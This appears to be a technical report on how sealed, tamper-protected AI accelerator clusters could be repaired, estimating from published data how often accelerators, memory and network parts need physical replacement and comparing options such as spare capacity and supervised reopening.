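# Repairing AI Hardware Inside Sealed Enclosures: Failure Rates, Reopening and Tampering

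## Why sealed AI hardware may have to be reopened

Sealed AI hardware is a proposed tool for governing AI. The chips that train and run AI models would sit inside enclosures that reveal or prevent physical tampering, so that a regulator or a rival government could trust the evidence the chips produce about their own use. But large clusters of these chips break down constantly, and some failures can be fixed only if a technician opens the machine and replaces a part, which the enclosure would obstruct.

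### What a training cluster consists of

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the model while the chip works on it, and they sit beside the chip in the same package so that data can move quickly between them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the bandwidth between an Nvidia H100 and its HBM at about 3 terabytes a second, compared with 900 gigabytes a second over the links to neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the machine. Technicians cannot replace HBM separately in the field, so when it fails permanently they have to replace the whole accelerator.

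A server holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), their memory, storage drives, power supplies and network cards. In newer designs, server-like units called trays slide into a cabinet called a rack. Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 accelerators in trays that each hold four accelerators, two CPUs and four network cards. Separate trays hold the switches that let all 72 accelerators exchange data at high speed. Each accelerator can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so tubes carry liquid coolant directly to the chips, whereas older servers use fans.

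Optical cables run from the network cards to switches that join the racks into a cluster. At Meta, one layer of switches connects the accelerators in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators inevitably spans several buildings.

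Technicians can replace many of these parts on site. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), an account of machine repair at Google, counts over 100 field-replaceable units in each machine. The component types it lists include accelerators, CPUs, memory modules, motherboards, network cards, drives, fans, power supplies and several kinds of cable. It does not list HBM separately.

### Why anyone would seal it

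States that compete over AI hesitate to restrain their own developers without good evidence that their rivals are doing the same. Gathering that evidence by ordinary inspection could expose secrets, and no inspectorate exists that every major power would trust with those secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using a device instead of a trusted inspector, an idea they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG.

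The device has two parts. One is the guarantee processor, a small auxiliary chip that sits between the accelerator and everything else and can read the data and instructions that pass. If a treaty capped the computation used to train a model, the guarantee processors across a cluster could count the operations, combine their counts and sign a certificate that the total stayed below the cap. The operator, who runs the hardware and has to show compliance, could give the certificate to a verifier, such as a regulator or a treaty body, without revealing the model. The certificate is an example of a governance guarantee, a claim about how hardware is or will be used that outsiders can rely on because the hardware backs it. Engineers could also program the guarantee processor to block work that breaks a rule.

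The second part is the enclosure, which protects both chips from tampering by the machine's owner. Without it, an operator with the right tools could reset the counter or feed the guarantee processor false readings.

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector find traces of interference, but does not prevent it. That is enough for claims about past use, because the verifier only needs to know that nobody altered the hardware while it was producing its records.

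A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a breach and reacts, for example by erasing the secret keys that sign the certificates or by permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider such a response necessary for guarantees about future use, because a state that has decided to break a treaty openly has no reason to avoid leaving traces of tampering.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls on chip providers to use anti-tamper technology from design through integration, because an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can plant a backdoor in it.

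No one is publicly known to run an AI cluster sealed in this way. Sealed computing devices do exist, but they are small. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, all from IBM and Private Machines. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that engineers have not extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

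Operators currently face inspection rather than sealing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported in December that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification tool, and will send inspectors to check chips on site, so that fewer end up in restricted countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today. Evidence about repairing a sealed cluster therefore has to come from ordinary clusters, other kinds of sealed equipment and arms control.

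### Design goal 20

The twentieth of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals for flexHEG is that the system should not make accelerators substantially less reliable. A designer can meet this goal by allowing regular maintenance or by configuring the cluster to tolerate the failure of some parts.

The goal is one of several meant to avoid burdening AI developers. The paper's rough threshold for a significant cost increase is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires the system, and 20% where the system has high-level support. The cost of spare hardware that sits idle until something breaks has to fit within that allowance.

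Goal 7, resistance to invasive attacks, is harder to meet if the enclosure allows maintenance, because any provision for maintenance gives somebody a legitimate way in. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open again after closing, but they do not know whether the hardware permits it. They plan to investigate how often AI accelerators need maintenance and how far that frequency could realistically fall. They leave the maintenance protocols to a future development project.

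Sealed AI hardware may have to be reopened for repair because clusters fail often. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 accelerators. They counted any event that stopped the job as an interruption, whether or not a part was broken.

The enclosure can also cause failures. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands, and if the response to an alarm is to disable the accelerator, a false alarm is as bad as a breakdown. They add that a physical enclosure might stop developers from doing maintenance and dealing with failed hardware. They think this drawback may be acceptable, but that designers should minimize it.

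### One broken accelerator, from fault to return

Operators have published enough about their routines to show how an ordinary cluster handles a single fault. For example, during a training job that spans thousands of accelerators, one of the eight in a server might have memory errors that its built-in correction cannot fix.

Large jobs usually run in lockstep, so one failure stops the job and sends every accelerator back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Software then looks for the source of the failure. Meta's tool collects traces from all the accelerators every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which one the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

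The fault may not need repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first require a reset, repair or replacement. Training can resume on the same hardware after an uncorrectable memory error if the accelerator contains the damage and only the affected process crashes, but in this example the errors come back.

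Monitoring software marks the server as unhealthy, and the scheduler stops sending it work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this routine for a fleet of several thousand GPUs. The job restarts on other accelerators. Meta can keep a few on standby for this, and its engineers found that a restart took up to 10 minutes with around 100,000 accelerators. Meanwhile, the operator tries to fix the server remotely by rebooting or power cycling it.

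When that does not help, the server goes through testing, which at Google includes many hours of stress tests. A diagnostic system then identifies the suspect parts from the test results, sensor readings and error logs. Each type of part has its own repair plan. For a suspect CPU, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in), then replaces it if the fault persists, and then replaces the motherboard if that fails too. The server is tested again after every attempt, and expert technicians take over the diagnosis after too many failed rounds. The wait for a technician is longer than the tests, according to Wen and colleagues. In this case, the technician reseats the accelerator, the errors return, and the technician installs a new one.

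Companies that rent their machines leave repairs to the vendor. In *SIGMA* (2025), an uncorrectable hardware fault automatically opens a ticket with Microsoft's Azure cloud, which takes the physical machine out of service for repair and moves the customer's work to a healthy one. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found that many of its own hardware failures needed vendor repair.

A repaired server must pass an acceptance test before it rejoins the cluster. For the Beam fleet, this test lasts 2 to 2.5 hours and stresses the accelerators, the CPU and the connections between them. *Guard* (2026) treated three rounds of triage within a week as sufficient evidence that a server needed replacement rather than another repair.

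Much of this sequence would carry on unchanged if the server sat in a sealed enclosure, because software does it over the network.

| Step in the ordinary cycle | With the server sealed |
|---|---|
| Software finds the faulty server | Works as before |
| Scheduler isolates it and the job restarts elsewhere | Works as before |
| Operator reboots it or cycles the power | Works, if a battery keeps the enclosure's sensors running meanwhile |
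| Stress tests and automated diagnosis | Work, though nobody can look inside to confirm the result |
| Technician reseats a part or cable | Blocked for everything inside the wall |
| Technician or vendor swaps a part | Blocked, and the verifier has no record of the new part |
| Acceptance test before return | Works, but a pass is no evidence that nobody altered the server |

A sealed enclosure blocks steps that an ordinary repair may repeat several times. Good remote diagnosis would help. HardwareDx classifies parts as faulty or sound with over 95% precision and recall, so a technician could often open the enclosure only once, with the right replacement part.

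How much repair work a seal blocks also depends on what it encloses, and Petrie and Aarne consider everything from a single chip to an entire data centre. When a machine reports several accelerators missing at once, HardwareDx recommends work on the PCIe connections in 76.3% of cases and on the accelerators themselves in only 8.5%. A technician could still reach many of those connections if each accelerator had its own enclosure, but not if the whole server were enclosed. The long cables between racks are less of a problem because the guarantee processor can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, so an operator can replace a cable without weakening the guarantee. However, switches that compute on the data as it passes have to decrypt it, so they need the same protection as the accelerators.

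If a server has a tamper-responsive enclosure, a technician who opens it to change a fan could trigger the response and destroy eight working accelerators, unless the designers have provided an authorised way to suspend the response. Suspending it creates a maintenance window, during which the enclosure itself does not guarantee protection against tampering. The window lasts until someone verifies the protection again.

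### Four answers

The literature on hardware governance describes four ways to deal with hardware failures inside sealed enclosures, most of them only in outline. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the enclosure shut permanently and including more accelerators than the system needs, so that it keeps working after a few fail. Designers could instead make the sealed unit small enough for a technician to remove and replace whole, which suits the basic design of Petrie and colleagues, in which every accelerator has its own enclosure. The operator could also reopen the enclosure under supervision, either through the structured access protocols that Petrie and Aarne also suggest or in front of the inspectors and tamper-proof cameras that the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for. Finally, the operator could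 make repairs freely and let inspectors check a random sample of chips for tampering afterwards, the kind of inspection that Baker (2023) proposes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

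## How often accelerators, memory and network parts need physical repair

All four answers depend on how often somebody has to open a machine. If a site with 100,000 accelerators needed one opened per day, a small team of inspectors could watch every repair. If it needed 25 opened per day, plus repairs to drives, power supplies and cables, supervised repair would be a permanent operation with its own staff. Published figures are compatible with both rates. Operators mostly report how often a training job stops, because a stopped job costs them money, but a job can stop for many reasons that don't require opening a machine.

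Comparing the figures requires separating errors, interruptions, software fixes, reseating and replacement. An error is a message in a log, and the machine may already have dealt with the problem itself. Software can clear many interruptions by restarting the program, resetting the accelerator or rebooting the server.

Only reseating and replacement need a technician, so only they require opening the sealed enclosure. Reseating leaves the same parts inside, but replacement brings in a part the verifier has never examined.

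### Thousands of errors for each replaced accelerator

The number of errors can differ greatly from the number of replacements, as on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois that serves researchers across the United States. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed Delta's 448 Nvidia A100s for 895 days and its 608 newer H100s for 146 days, with both periods ending in March 2025. They searched the system logs for error codes that often need an engineer's attention, and counted repeats of the same message from one GPU within five seconds as a single error.

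The logs contained 14,821 such errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. Over the same periods, staff replaced four A100s that no longer booted and two H100s with memory faults that the chips could not work around. Across both models, that is about one replacement for every 2,800 serious errors.

Most of the errors had little to do with worn-out hardware. Nearly two thirds were memory-management errors, which occur when a program uses an invalid memory address or when the driver or the hardware has a bug. Almost a quarter came from the GPU system processor, a small processor on the chip that handles some of the driver's work and sometimes stops responding. A GPU reset or a reboot clears that fault.

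Memory was the weak point on the H100s. HBM stores extra bits that let the chip correct a single wrong bit, but it usually cannot correct two wrong bits together. After an uncorrectable error, the chip marks the faulty row of memory and substitutes a spare row at the next reset. The H100s had 24 uncorrectable errors. The substitution worked in 16 cases and failed in eight, and staff replaced two GPUs. At these rates, about one H100 in ten would have an uncorrectable memory error in a year, but only about one in 120 would need replacing.

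A server that needs only a reset can still be out of use for many hours. After one of these memory errors, an H100 server accepted no new jobs for 19 hours, until it had been drained of work and reset. A verifier would have nothing to check afterwards, but an operator counting downtime would record a serious failure.

### Faults that a restart or a reset clears

*Leto* cites two outside figures for how often a restart resolves a failure without any work on the hardware. Restarting training on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a separate study with 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

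Not all of the remaining failures needed a technician, because *Leto* groups faults that need a reset with faults that need a new part. Physical repair was therefore needed for at most 77% of failures at ByteDance and at most 27% in the smaller study.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200s. Nvidia's driver reported a numeric error code for ten of them, and Nvidia assigns each code a remedy. The recommended first step was to restart the program for two of the failures, reset the GPU for six and reboot the server for two. Nvidia did not recommend replacing a part as the first step for any of the ten.

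The operators did replace hardware during the wider observation period, but nobody renewed the GPU software licences afterwards. The servers therefore could not rejoin the cluster, and automatic attempts to restart the training job failed for hours. A sealed cluster would need more administration of this kind, because somebody would also have to enrol each new part by recording its identity and physical baseline for later checks.

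Slow connections are another common fault that software can usually fix. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the most frequent problem on IBM's Vela cluster was a PCIe link falling back to the speed of an older generation. IBM's engineers had not found the cause, but resetting the device, often by rebooting, fixed at least 95% of cases.

### How often a training job stops

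The best-known figure for interruptions comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, released in 2024. The job ran on up to 16,384 H100s and was stopped by 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, as Lablup recounts. With eight accelerators per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or more if Meta did not use all the servers throughout.

Failure rates can differ widely within one company. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two Meta clusters of the same design, with 24,000 A100s between them. Its failure rates are for jobs that used more than 128 GPUs, and a failure means that a server stopped responding or that the job crashed within minutes of a critical health check failing. The larger cluster, which trained language models among other things, had 6.50 failures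 per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 2.34 for the smaller one, which was used mainly for computer vision.

On the larger cluster, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug was the dominant cause in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in early summer 2024. New health checks also raised it by exposing faults that had probably existed already, so closer monitoring can make a cluster appear less reliable.

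Salpekar and colleagues give the most detailed recent breakdown, for the Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. They list 678 interruptions, which would take about 74 days of training at that rate.

| Cause of interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
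| Communication timeouts between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU compute faults | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% |
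| Other or unknown | 12 | 1.8% |

The causes that plainly involve hardware add up to only about 65%, so the 78% must include some of the vaguer ones. The PCIe device category includes drives that a firmware bug had locked into read-only mode and GPUs with memory and parity errors. The drive failures began in software, but a GPU with parity errors may need replacing. Kernel faults usually went away after a reboot.

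Shares like these depend on the cluster and on what its operator monitors. Lablup reproduces a ByteDance breakdown of failures across about 1,500 servers, in which memory errors made up 38.9%. In Lablup's own small cluster, NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, accounted for five of the 17 failures, the most of any category with a clear technical cause.

Salpekar and colleagues also state that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. This does not follow from the rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight accelerators per server, the cluster's 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

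The paper first presents the figure as an estimate from Meta's studies and later attributes it to production data, without showing the calculation in either place. The figure may come from Meta's older clusters, because the rate of 6.50 that Kokolis and colleagues measured there gives one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators. Their projection of 0.23 hours between failures at 131,072 accelerators also scales to 18 minutes at 100,000. If this inference is right, the interval describes A100 clusters in 2023 and 2024, and the newer job was nearly three times as reliable.

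One bad machine can stop a job repeatedly, so the number of interruptions can exceed the number of broken parts. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers, after investigations that each took several hours to several days.

Lablup found something similar in 224 training sessions over 73 days, where three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from jobs. That concentration may not reflect faulty hardware. The main training job needed 60 servers, so every session left out three. Operators also kept some servers out deliberately by giving them small tasks, because they suspected those servers of slowing the job. If they suspected the same three for long enough, those three would account for most exclusions even if nothing in them was broken.

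Counting interruptions can also underestimate the number of broken parts. GPU compute faults fell from first to fourth among the causes of interruptions in Meta's job, partly because Meta began to isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively. An accelerator that engineers remove before it fails doesn't interrupt the job, but it may still need replacing.

### Repairs that need a technician

Over two years of operating its Vela cluster, IBM reported that an average of 2% of servers crashed each month, and 5% at worst. These rates count servers, not individual accelerators. The main cause was faults in the baseboard, the circuit board that carries a server's GPUs. Faults in the NVLink system that connects the GPUs were less common. Either fault meant removing the GPU system from the cluster for repair or replacement, usually by the vendor. Failed memory modules on the server's main board were quicker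 to fix because IBM's own staff could replace them.

A crash rate of 2% of servers a month comes to 24% a year. If each crash came from one bad accelerator out of eight, about 3% of accelerators a year would need replacing. But a vendor that replaces the whole baseboard removes eight accelerators at once, and most of them may still work. The number replaced per repair matters to a verifier as much as the failure rate, because it determines how many trusted chips leave the site and how many unfamiliar ones arrive.

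Crash counts also leave out faults that only slow a server down. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* describes a job on 768 GPUs that suddenly ran almost three times slower without crashing. The engineers checked all 96 servers and found a faulty power card in one of them. That server had cut each of its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150 to protect itself, and the other 95 had to wait for it at every step.

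The best data on reseating comes from network cards. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) compares a card Meta designed with a vendor's card on the same type of server over ten months. These were general-purpose servers, so the rates may differ in a training cluster.

| | Meta's card | Vendor's card |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that ended in a new card | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Reseating attempts that solved the problem | 63.2% | 38.8% |
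| Automated diagnoses that found the right cause | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Average time to repair | 125.5 hours | 197.9 hours |

Technicians rarely replaced either card, and plugging the old one back in often worked. A rule requiring the verifier to approve new parts would therefore not cover most of the times a technician handles a network card. The diagnoses were also wrong more often than right, so technicians may have to reopen a machine after a failed repair.

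About 60% of the repair events for Meta's card came from two software and compatibility problems rather than hardware faults. One was a firmware bug that prevented servers from starting up over the network. It affected about 3% of the cards, led staff to open hundreds of repair tickets, and took engineers three weeks to find. Without the two problems, the rate settled at 0.2 to 0.9 failures per 1,000 servers per month.

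At this rate, 12,500 servers would have three to eleven failures a month. Training servers often have eight or more network cards, so 20 to 90 a month is more realistic for a large AI site. At the swap rates in the table, only a few of these failures would lead to a card being replaced.

When a GPU disappears from the server's internal connections, the cause is often a loose fitting or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling, according to Cui and colleagues. Delta's A100s had ten such errors. Repair advice at Google similarly attributed missing accelerators to the PCIe connections far more often than to the accelerators themselves.

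### How many accelerators operators replace

On Delta, 4 of 448 A100s were replaced in 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and 2 of 608 H100s were replaced in 146 days, or 0.82% a year. The combined rate is 0.45% a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses this combined rate, which matches the published counts.

They propose that the US export control agency ask owners at random to send in particular chips, to show that nobody has smuggled them into a prohibited country. They argue that owners would hardly notice the extra work, since about nine of every 2,000 chips already need replacing each year. A low replacement rate is a cautious assumption for that argument, because more routine replacements would make the requests even less noticeable. It is an optimistic assumption for sealed hardware, because each replacement may require opening the enclosure.

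One reason to doubt that a large training cluster would do as well is that the rate is based on six replacements. With so few events, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.0%. For the H100s, with two replacements, the range is roughly 0.1% to 3%.

The other reason is that Delta's GPUs were used less heavily than those in a training cluster. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, while the main training job on Lablup's cluster ran about 97% of the time. Utilisation and running time are different measures, but the figures suggest very different workloads. Kokolis and colleagues found that Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often on its larger research cluster as on its smaller one, and suggest heavier workloads as a possible explanation. Failure rates differed by almost the same factor, 2.8, so here they were a fair guide to relative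 replacement rates. The comparison does not show how many GPUs Meta replaced on either cluster.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a much higher figure. It attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in their HBM, equivalent to about 6% and 3% of the accelerators per year, or 9% together. The replacement rate would be that high only if every one of these faults led to a new accelerator, and the evidence from Delta suggests that many would have ended in a reset.

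The same calculation for Meta's later job gives a lower rate. Interruptions from HBM, GPU compute, on-chip memory and the GPU's thermal parts total 214, or about 3.3% of accelerators a year. If every PCIe fault had also come from a GPU, the figure would be 5.2%. Compute faults fell most, from about 6% a year to 0.8%, while HBM faults, which require replacing the whole accelerator when they are permanent, fell only from 3% to 2.4%.

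### New machines, larger memories and liquid cooling

Replacement rates for a cluster that has settled down leave out its first weeks or months, when weak parts fail. Delta went through extensive testing, hardware replacements and software fixes before it opened to users. Cui and colleagues calculate that serious errors occurred every 0.15 hours on average during that period, compared with every 1.4 hours afterwards. The six replacements all date from the later period, so the 0.45% rate excludes early failures.

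New types of hardware can go through a similar phase even when individual parts are sound. Gupta and colleagues report that servers with Meta's own network card were unexpectedly unavailable 9.11% of the time at first, and that this fell to 0.74% in six months, mainly because engineers fixed the start-up bug.

Another Meta paper, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), reports that the rate of training failures on newly introduced AMD MI350X accelerators more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with memory faults and silent data corruption. Before a server joins the training pool, Meta tests it by repeating calculations on all its GPUs and comparing the results. If one GPU's results differ from the others, that GPU is probably faulty, and software quarantines the server. This check caught more than twice as many cases of silent corruption as the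 vendor's own tool.

Because some parts fail early, an operator who tests a server heavily before sealing it will find many of the weakest ones while technicians can still reach them. If the enclosure arrives sealed from a factory, somebody has to do the same testing there, or requests to open it will be most frequent in its first months at the site.

Larger memories may raise the rate. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s. They attribute this mainly to capacity, since the H100s had 96 GB of HBM each and the A100s had 40 GB. Both chips can replace at most 512 faulty memory rows with spares, even though the H100 has more memory. Newer accelerators have more still, with 192 GB on a B200 in Lablup's cluster and 288 GB on an MI350X. Their repair mechanisms may also have improved, so the H100's error rates do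 not necessarily apply to them.

Delta's liquid-cooled GPUs had the lowest replacement rate of any system described here. Their temperatures averaged 37°C to 40°C and stayed below 50°C, which may partly explain the low rate, but so may the lighter workload and the small number of events. Cooling problems caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators.

Neither result is strong evidence about a rack such as the NVL72, in which 72 accelerators share a coolant supply and a set of switch trays. A leak or pump failure there could stop many healthy accelerators at once. The repair would require a technician but no new accelerator, so a count of replaced chips would not include it.

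### A range for a site with 100,000 accelerators

Applying each published rate to a site with 100,000 accelerators, eight per server, makes the rates comparable. The results are rough because real clusters differ in age, workload and monitoring.

| Event | Source | Published or derived rate | Events per day at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the logs, H100s | Cui and colleagues | 7.5 per GPU per year | about 2,050 |
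| Failures of large jobs | Kokolis and colleagues | 6.50 and 2.34 per 1,000 servers per day | 81 and 29 |
| Failures of all kinds, B200s | Lablup | 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day | 61 |
| Interruptions, Llama 3 | Meta's 2024 report | 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day | 47 |
| Interruptions, 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 29 |
| Interruptions from GPU and HBM faults, Llama 3 | Meta's 2024 report | 9% of accelerators per year | 25 |
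| Interruptions from GPU and HBM faults, 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% of accelerators per year | 9 |
| Server crashes | *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | 2% of servers per month | 8 |
| Accelerators replaced | Cui and colleagues | 0.45% of accelerators per year | 1.2 |

A reasonable range for accelerator replacements is 0.5% to 9% a year, which would be about 1.4 to 25 a day at the site. The lower figure comes from actual replacements on a small, lightly used system. The upper figure comes from a large training job on hardware that was then fairly new, and it counts every GPU fault as a replacement.

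The true rate is probably in the lower half of the range for a cluster that has passed its early months. Meta's later job had about a third as many GPU and memory faults per accelerator as the Llama 3 job, and resets clear some such faults. A rate between 1% and 3% would mean about three to eight replacements a day. The true rate could still be higher, because counts of interruptions leave out accelerators that engineers remove during testing or before they fail.

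Other parts add to the number of openings. At the rates in Meta's later job, the site would have about five interruptions a day from PCIe devices, one to two from drives, and about as many from network switches and cables as from drives. Some of these need only a software fix, and a technician could reach some of the others without breaking a seal, depending on what the enclosure contains. Reseating parts and servicing fans and power supplies would add to this work. Spare capacity could let an operator postpone much of it but would not reduce the number of parts that break.

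The range would narrow most if operators published how many accelerators technicians physically replace each year in a large training cluster, as a fraction of the number installed. Large operators already collect this figure. Zhang and colleagues list a hardware-swap rate among the metrics that Meta tracks for its Nvidia and AMD accelerators, but they do not publish the value. It would be useful for operators to report a cluster's first months separately from its later life, state whether staff replaced single accelerators or whole baseboards, and count the times technicians opened a machine without installing anything new. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with a 1% annual replacement rate would have about 100 replacements in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

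## Never reopen: spare capacity and broken parts left in place

The simplest way to handle breakdowns is to make no physical repairs, an approach engineers call fail-in-place. The operator closes the enclosure once, switches off whatever breaks inside, and opens it again only when the hardware is ready for scrap. This would cut openings at a large site from several a day to none, but the cluster would lose capacity every year.

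The security argument for never reopening an enclosure is strong. If nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, every opening is a violation, so the verifier only has to check whether it has been opened. Maintenance never interrupts the protection, no unfamiliar parts arrive, and broken accelerators stay on site.

If an enclosure will never be reopened, designers could also use protection that a repair would destroy. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure wall containing a conductive mesh, with a secret key derived from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Cutting the wall changes the mesh and destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer sign certificates. This works without a battery, but regenerating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors back it up. An honest technician who cut through the wall would also destroy the key, which is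 a serious drawback only if the enclosure needs repairs.

The enclosure would not have to stay shut for long. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that accelerators stop being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches, so an accelerator bought just before a launch would need to last about four years.

A large enclosure is quicker to design because it does not have to fit closely around each accelerator, but the more accelerators it contains, the more likely it is that one will fail. The spare accelerators that Petrie and Aarne suggest would work like the spare memory in solid-state drives, which replaces regions that wear out. Accelerators already have spare memory rows that do this on a small scale.

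### How many accelerators a sealed rack would lose

A simple model shows how much spare capacity this would take. Suppose that every accelerator has the same chance of failing permanently in any year, regardless of its age and of what happens to the others. If the yearly replacement rate is r, one accelerator survives t years with probability exp(−rt), and all n accelerators in an enclosure survive with probability exp(−nrt). The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

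P = 1 − exp(−nrt)

With n accelerators and a replacement rate r, the average number lost after time t is n × (1 − exp(−rt)). For a rack of 72 accelerators, that number differs greatly between replacement rates of 0.5% and 9%.

| Replacement rate per year | Chance of at least one loss in one year | Average number lost in four years | Chance of losing more than eight in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
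| 0.5% | 30% | 1.4 | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 51% | 2.8 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 76% | 5.5 | 10% |
| 3% | 88% | 8.1 | 43% |
| 9% | 99.8% | 21.8 | above 99.9% |

The last column matters if the operator treats eight of the 72 accelerators as spares. That leaves 64, which is convenient for dividing up a model because it can be halved repeatedly. Eight spares are almost always enough at a replacement rate of 1%, usually enough at 2%, and almost never enough at 9%.

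The rate used in the formula is higher than the replacement rate in an ordinary cluster, because a sealed rack also loses the accelerators that a technician would have fixed by reseating them.

The model also assumes that the failure rate is constant over time and that failures are independent of each other. Heavy testing before the enclosure closes would remove many of the early failures that break the first assumption. The independence assumption is riskier. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) reports about a dozen "class failures" in three years of server repairs at Microsoft's Azure, in which a whole batch of components from the same manufacturing period became suspect and the operator usually replaced them all. Class failures caused about 5% of repair requests, but they often affected a large share of the servers in a cluster at once.

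A defective batch of HBM could use up every spare in a sealed rack within weeks, even if the industry's average replacement rate were low. An operator could reduce the risk by mixing accelerators from different production batches in each enclosure, so that one bad batch would disable a few accelerators in every rack rather than all of them in some racks.

### Working around a dead accelerator

Spare accelerators are useful only if the others can keep working when one breaks, which depends partly on the network. In an NVL72, the other 71 accelerators can still communicate through the central switches when one fails, and a failed tray removes only four accelerators from the rack.

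Google's TPUs form a grid in which each chip passes data through its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne expect even one dead chip to cause significant routing problems. Since the fourth generation of TPUs, Google has built its large systems from blocks of 64 chips, with optical switches between the blocks. If a block has a fault, the operator can connect a healthy one in its place.

This solves the routing problem by giving up 64 chips when one fails, which is acceptable if a technician will soon repair the block. In a block that nobody can repair, even the lowest replacement rate, 0.5% a year, would mean a 72% chance of at least one dead chip after four years. Smaller jobs could still use the healthy chips in a damaged block, but large training jobs would run out of intact blocks. A sealed grid would need routing that tolerates missing chips inside a block.

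The software also has to work around failed parts, and it largely can when running trained models. *ReviveMoE*, from Huawei, describes a recovery system for cases where a failed accelerator may never come back. The system moves users' requests to healthy accelerators and rebuilds the communication links without the failed one. On an 80-accelerator installation running the DeepSeek V3 model, recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

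DeepSeek V3 consists partly of many specialised sub-networks, or experts, and the system can also drop the experts that were on the dead accelerator. Losing one thirty-second of them barely reduced accuracy. The design handles isolated failures of single accelerators, but not the loss of several servers at once.

Training is harder to adapt because the accelerators in a large job usually run in lockstep. Salpekar and colleagues divided Meta's training job into replicas, each with thousands of accelerators working on its own share of the data. When an accelerator fails, only its replica stops, and the others keep training. In a test with about 98,000 accelerators, this reduced the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. The stopped replica needs a working replacement accelerator before it can rejoin, so a sealed site would have to hold spares or accept smaller replicas over time.

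### Computers that ran without repairs

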